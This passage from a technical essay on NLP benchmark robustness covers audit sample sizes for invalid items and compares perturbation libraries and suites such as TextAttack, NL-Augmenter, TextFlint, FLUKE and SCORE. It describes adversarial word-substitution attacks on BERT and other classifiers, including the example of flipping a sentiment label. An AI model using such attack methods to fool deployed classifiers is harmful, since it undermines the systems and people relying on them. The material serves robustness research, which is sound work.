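The right sample size depends on the claim. For the MMLU result, auditing 100 items would be a useful start, because that is easily enough to distinguish an invalid share of 18% from one of 2%. A two-point drop from 90% needs a larger audit, because with *c* = 0 an invalid share of 2.2% would explain the entire drop, and finding no invalid items in a sample of 100 would not rule out that share. Finding none in a sample of 300 would limit the contribution of invalid items to about 0.9 points.

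Metrics that give credit only when a model answers every variant in a set correctly require even larger audits. To be confident that at most 2% of eight-variant sets contain an invalid item, an evaluator has to show that no more than about 0.25% of variants are invalid, which takes a sample of roughly 1,200 variants with no faults. Sampling whole sets is better because it measures the share of sets with an invalid item directly, without assuming that faults are independent. If 150 randomly chosen sets (also 1,200 variants) have no faults, that share is probably below 2%.

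Outsiders can audit only part of Humanity's First Exam. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 112 questions are public and the other 432 are private. If the public questions form 28 complete families, they include 84 variants. Even if all 84 were sound, about a dozen of the 408 variants could still be faulty, and each could spoil a different family. This bound is no tighter than the one from Astra's score, so a better estimate would have to come from Google or an auditor with access to the private questions.

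These limits hold only if auditors notice every fault. If they miss one in five, the limit on the invalid share for a clean sample of 100 rises from 3% to 3.7%. An evaluator can estimate the miss rate by planting variants with known faults in the sample and counting how many the auditors catch.

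## Perturbation libraries and robustness suites

Perturbation libraries are collections of ready-made programs for editing test items. They save each research group from writing its own code. They also let other researchers reuse the same edits, which makes auditing a few hundred edited items more worthwhile.

A library can standardise the edit functions, their settings, the random seed, the automatic constraints and the metric. In TextFlint, for example, a configuration file specifies the task, the edits and their settings, such as a rate of 0.3 for simulated scanning errors ("l1ke" for "like"). But the user still has to decide whether an edit suits the task. One TextFlint function changes "He has 3 sisters" to "He has 2 sisters". This is harmless if the task is to label parts of speech, but it makes the answer key wrong if the question is how many sisters he has.

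### TextAttack's four parts

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack into four parts. One of its examples starts from "Perfect performance by the actor", which a classifier labels positive.

1. The goal function defines success. Here, the classifier has to give an answer other than "positive".
2. The transformation proposes edits, such as replacing "perfect" with words that have similar embeddings.
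3. The constraints reject some of the proposals, for instance those that change a word's part of speech.
4. The search method chooses which proposals to try, and in what order.

The attack arrived at "Spotless performance by the actor", which the classifier labelled negative.

TextAttack rebuilds 16 published attacks from such parts, so a researcher can replace one part and keep the other three. Morris and colleagues did this in their re-evaluation of TextFooler. They attacked BERT on short film reviews with two search methods and two sets of constraints:

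| Attack success (%) | TextFooler's search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's constraints | 91.1 | 95.0 |
| Stricter constraints | 10.6 | 12.0 |

Changing the search method made a difference of at most four points, while changing the constraints made a difference of about 80.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) kept the search method the same and varied the constraints and the source of substitute words. On Yelp reviews, a search like TextFooler's succeeded 33.7% of the time with neighbours from an adjusted embedding, 54.3% with WordNet synonyms and 91.9% with words from HowNet, another lexical database.

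Two versions of the same attack can give different results. The developers of one genetic attack reported 97.0% success against an older type of network on IMDB reviews, but TextAttack's version reached 73.0%. TextAttack's developers had expected a lower figure because their version applies a stricter language-model check. Papers should therefore give the library version and settings along with the attack's name.

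None of the four parts checks that the original key is still correct. Yoo and colleagues state that their method assumes it is. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey that adopts the four-part scheme, also gives the edited text the original label by definition.

### NL-Augmenter's tags

NL-Augmenter came out of a workshop where participants submitted code instead of papers. From 170 submissions, Dhole and colleagues accepted 117 transformations and 23 filters. The filters select items with a given property, such as length or toxicity, without editing them. At least two reviewers looked at each transformation and its sample outputs. They rejected transformations that changed the meaning by an unknown amount or changed labels without tracking the changes. This review can catch a transformation that often fails, but it doesn't produce a validity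 rate for any benchmark.

Each transformation has tags for its languages, suitable tasks and expected effect on meaning. Of the 89 meaning tags, 40 are "always preserved", 33 "possibly changed" and 12 "always changed". People assigned these tags by judgement, and mistakes are easy to make. For example, a figure in the paper shows variants of "John likes expensive Italian pizzas" with a caption stating that the meaning almost always stays the same, but one variant changes the meaning by saying that John likes "cheap pizzas".

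The task tags are too broad to show whether a perturbation keeps the answer key correct. For example, a function that replaces amounts of money has the tag "text classification", which covers both sentiment and entailment. Changing a ticket price in a film review rarely affects the sentiment, but changing a sales figure can make an entailed statement false.

Dhole and colleagues tested some of the transformations on four classifiers. Transformations tagged "always preserved" lowered accuracy on short film reviews by 9.8 points on average, compared with 5.5 for those tagged "possibly changed". On entailment, the drops were 11.2 and 4.8 points. The researchers suggest that inconsistent tagging may explain this pattern. But an edit can keep the meaning and still be hard for a model. For example, replacing letters with look-alikes lowered accuracy on the film reviews from 94% to 56%.

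### TextFlint and HELM

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers 20 general transformations and 60 task-specific ones. One task is to judge a reviewer's opinion of a single aspect of a restaurant. If the aspect is the burgers, changing "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" reverses the key, while changing it to "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" preserves it. TextFlint has a separate function for each case. Its general transformations are riskier because they aren't designed around a particular key. One of them changes "He is studying NLP" to "He has studied NLP", which no longer supports the conclusion that he is studying it now.

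Gui and colleagues had three people rate each of about 50,000 original and edited texts for plausibility and grammar. They use the ratings to assign a confidence score to each evaluation result. But neither rating measures whether the answer key is still correct. For example, replacing words with antonyms lowered the ratings only slightly, and so did replacing them with synonyms.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a broad benchmark suite with some robustness tests. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) describes them as limited to character-level edits, typos and a small subset of contrast sets. The typos and other character edits keep the task the same only if readers can recover the original text. The contrast sets don't need this assumption because people wrote both the edits and the new answer keys.

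### FLUKE's human checks

FLUKE has stronger evidence because Otmakhova and colleagues had people check the edited items. They produced about 100 items for each of 17 kinds of edit in each of four classification tasks. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and a program discarded those that changed too much text. In the first stage of the human check, annotators judged whether each edit made the intended change and kept the text fluent. They accepted 93% of changes to a casual style and 73% of negations, but only 50% of changes to a word's derivation, such as "killed" to "assassinated".

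The second stage was the blind labelling described earlier, which showed how often each edit changed the key. When the task was to list the names in a text, replacing names and cultural terms with ones from other regions changed the key every time. The same replacement would rarely affect the sentiment of a film review.

The annotation cost €7,233. For arithmetic and instruction following, Otmakhova and colleagues used a cheaper procedure, in which they left out the kinds of edit that had done badly in the first stage and checked the remaining items themselves. They rejected an edit that added "or punctuation" to an instruction to avoid capital letters, because it made the task harder.

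FLUKE's metric is the share of items on which the model is right about one version and wrong about the other:

*U* = (100/*N*) Σ |*m*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|

Here *N* is the number of items, *o*ᵢ is 1 if the model answers the original item correctly and 0 if not, and *m*ᵢ is the same for the edited item. Because *U* also counts items that the model gets right only after the edit, random errors raise it. A model that had a 10% chance of failing each item, independently on each run, would have a *U* of about 18% even if the edits had no effect. Running the unedited items twice would show how much of *U* comes from chance.

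### SCORE's prompts and option orders

SCORE, developed at NVIDIA, changes the instructions around the questions, the order of the answer options and the random seed, but keeps the wording of the questions the same. Its code is part of the widely used evaluation framework lm-evaluation-harness, from EleutherAI. SCORE reports the range of a model's accuracy and its consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree. If nine out of ten answers are the same and the tenth is different, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, so the rate is 80%. Qwen-2 7B, a small open model, had a consistency rate of 95.8% across seeds on a set of exam questions but an accuracy of only 56.2%.

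Nalbandyan and colleagues call their ten prompts semantically similar, but they report no human check of this. One prompt tells the model to reply with a single letter, while several others ask it to think step by step. The single-letter prompt greatly lowered accuracy on both multiple-choice benchmarks, so the team excluded it from their later analysis to avoid exaggerating the effect. Mistral Large's lowest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 49.9% with this prompt, compared with a low of 59.2% across the rest of the suite. The prompt doesn't change the correct answers, but it probably makes the questions harder by stopping the model from working through them in writing.

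Reordering the options can invalidate an item if one option is "Both A and B". SCORE also puts every correct answer under the same letter within a run, so part of the range may reflect a model's bias toward certain letters.

These ranges can also mislead readers who are comparing models. Nalbandyan and colleagues note that two Llama models could score 70.5% and 69.5% on MMLU-Pro, or 75% and 63%, depending on the option order. The first pair combines the larger model's worst result with nearly the smaller model's best, and the second pair does roughly the reverse. The two results in a pair may come from different orders. A fair comparison would give both models the same order and report the gap for each order tested.

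### The tools compared

| | Edits | Match to task | Human validation | Maintenance | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | Character and word changes, chosen by search | User chooses the goal and constraints | None built in | Python package; developers planned to add new attacks | Attack success rate |
| NL-Augmenter | 117 transformations, from typos to paraphrases | Broad task tags | Reviewers read sample outputs | Open repository that takes contributions | Change in accuracy |
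| TextFlint | 80 transformations, plus attacks | 60 transformations for particular tasks | Ratings of plausibility and grammar | Toolkit and ready-made datasets | Change in the task's usual score |
| HELM's robustness tests | Character edits, typos, some contrast sets | New keys for contrast sets | People wrote the contrast sets | Part of a larger suite | One of several measures in HELM |
| FLUKE | 17 kinds of edit by GPT-4o | New label or answer where needed | Two stages for classification, authors' check for the rest | Published prompts, scripts and checked items | Share of items where correctness changes |
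| SCORE | Prompts, option order, seeds | Separate prompts for each benchmark | None reported | Code in lm-evaluation-harness, public leaderboard | Accuracy range and consistency rate |

FLUKE is the best choice of the six for an evaluator who needs evidence that the keys are correct, although it has few items, all in English. SCORE is easier to run on a large benchmark, and its edits are less likely to change a key. The other libraries offer more kinds of edit, but the user has to do most of the checking.

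### When many papers share a fault

Shared code makes results easier to compare, but it also spreads mistakes. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) took 16 of its 21 datasets from TextFlint, whose 16 attack recipes build on TextAttack. Fixed collections such as AdvGLUE and ImageNet-C carry the same risk, because everyone who uses them gets the same invalid items.

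Suppose a perturbation function makes 5% of items invalid, and models never match the original answer key on those items. If ten papers use the function on models with 90% accuracy, all ten will find a drop of about 4.5 points, even if the edit has no other effect. Their agreement would look like replication, but it would come from the same faulty function. Another group could test for this by writing its own version of the edit or by having people check the edited items.

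A shared library also makes a fault easier to fix. Yoo and colleagues found that the original code for two search methods could alter a text without rechecking the constraints. They added the missing check to their TextAttack versions, so later users don't have to find the problem again. The correction doesn't change results already published, and readers can tell which results used the corrected code only if the papers state the version.

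### A validity record for each edit and task

Developers could publish a validity record with each function, based on people answering edited and unedited items without seeing the key. This invented example is for a function that changes the tense of a sentence:

| | Film-review sentiment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | 1.2, one verb per text, seed 7 | 1.2, one verb in the premise, seed 7 |
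| How edits were chosen | Blind | Blind |
| Texts actually changed | 200 of 220 | 200 of 210 |
| Original key still correct | 190 | 121 |
| Different answer correct | 3 | 66 |
| No single correct answer | 7 | 13 |
| Human accuracy on the unedited items | 97% | 91% |
| Human accuracy on the valid edited items | 96% | 86% |

The validity rate is 95% for sentiment and 60.5% for entailment, so an evaluator could use the function on film reviews but would need new labels for many entailment items. The last two rows suggest that the edit also makes the valid entailment items somewhat harder for people.

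The number of texts changed matters because a model can look robust when a perturbation has altered very few of them. One of NL-Augmenter's transformations altered only 2% of the short movie reviews and had no effect on accuracy.

The record should also state the benchmark, the annotators' qualifications and their rate of agreement, and link to the checked items. If a language model writes the edits, the record should include the model's version and the full prompt, because changing either can change the validity rate. Evaluators who use the function in an adversarial search need a separate record based on the edits that the search selects.
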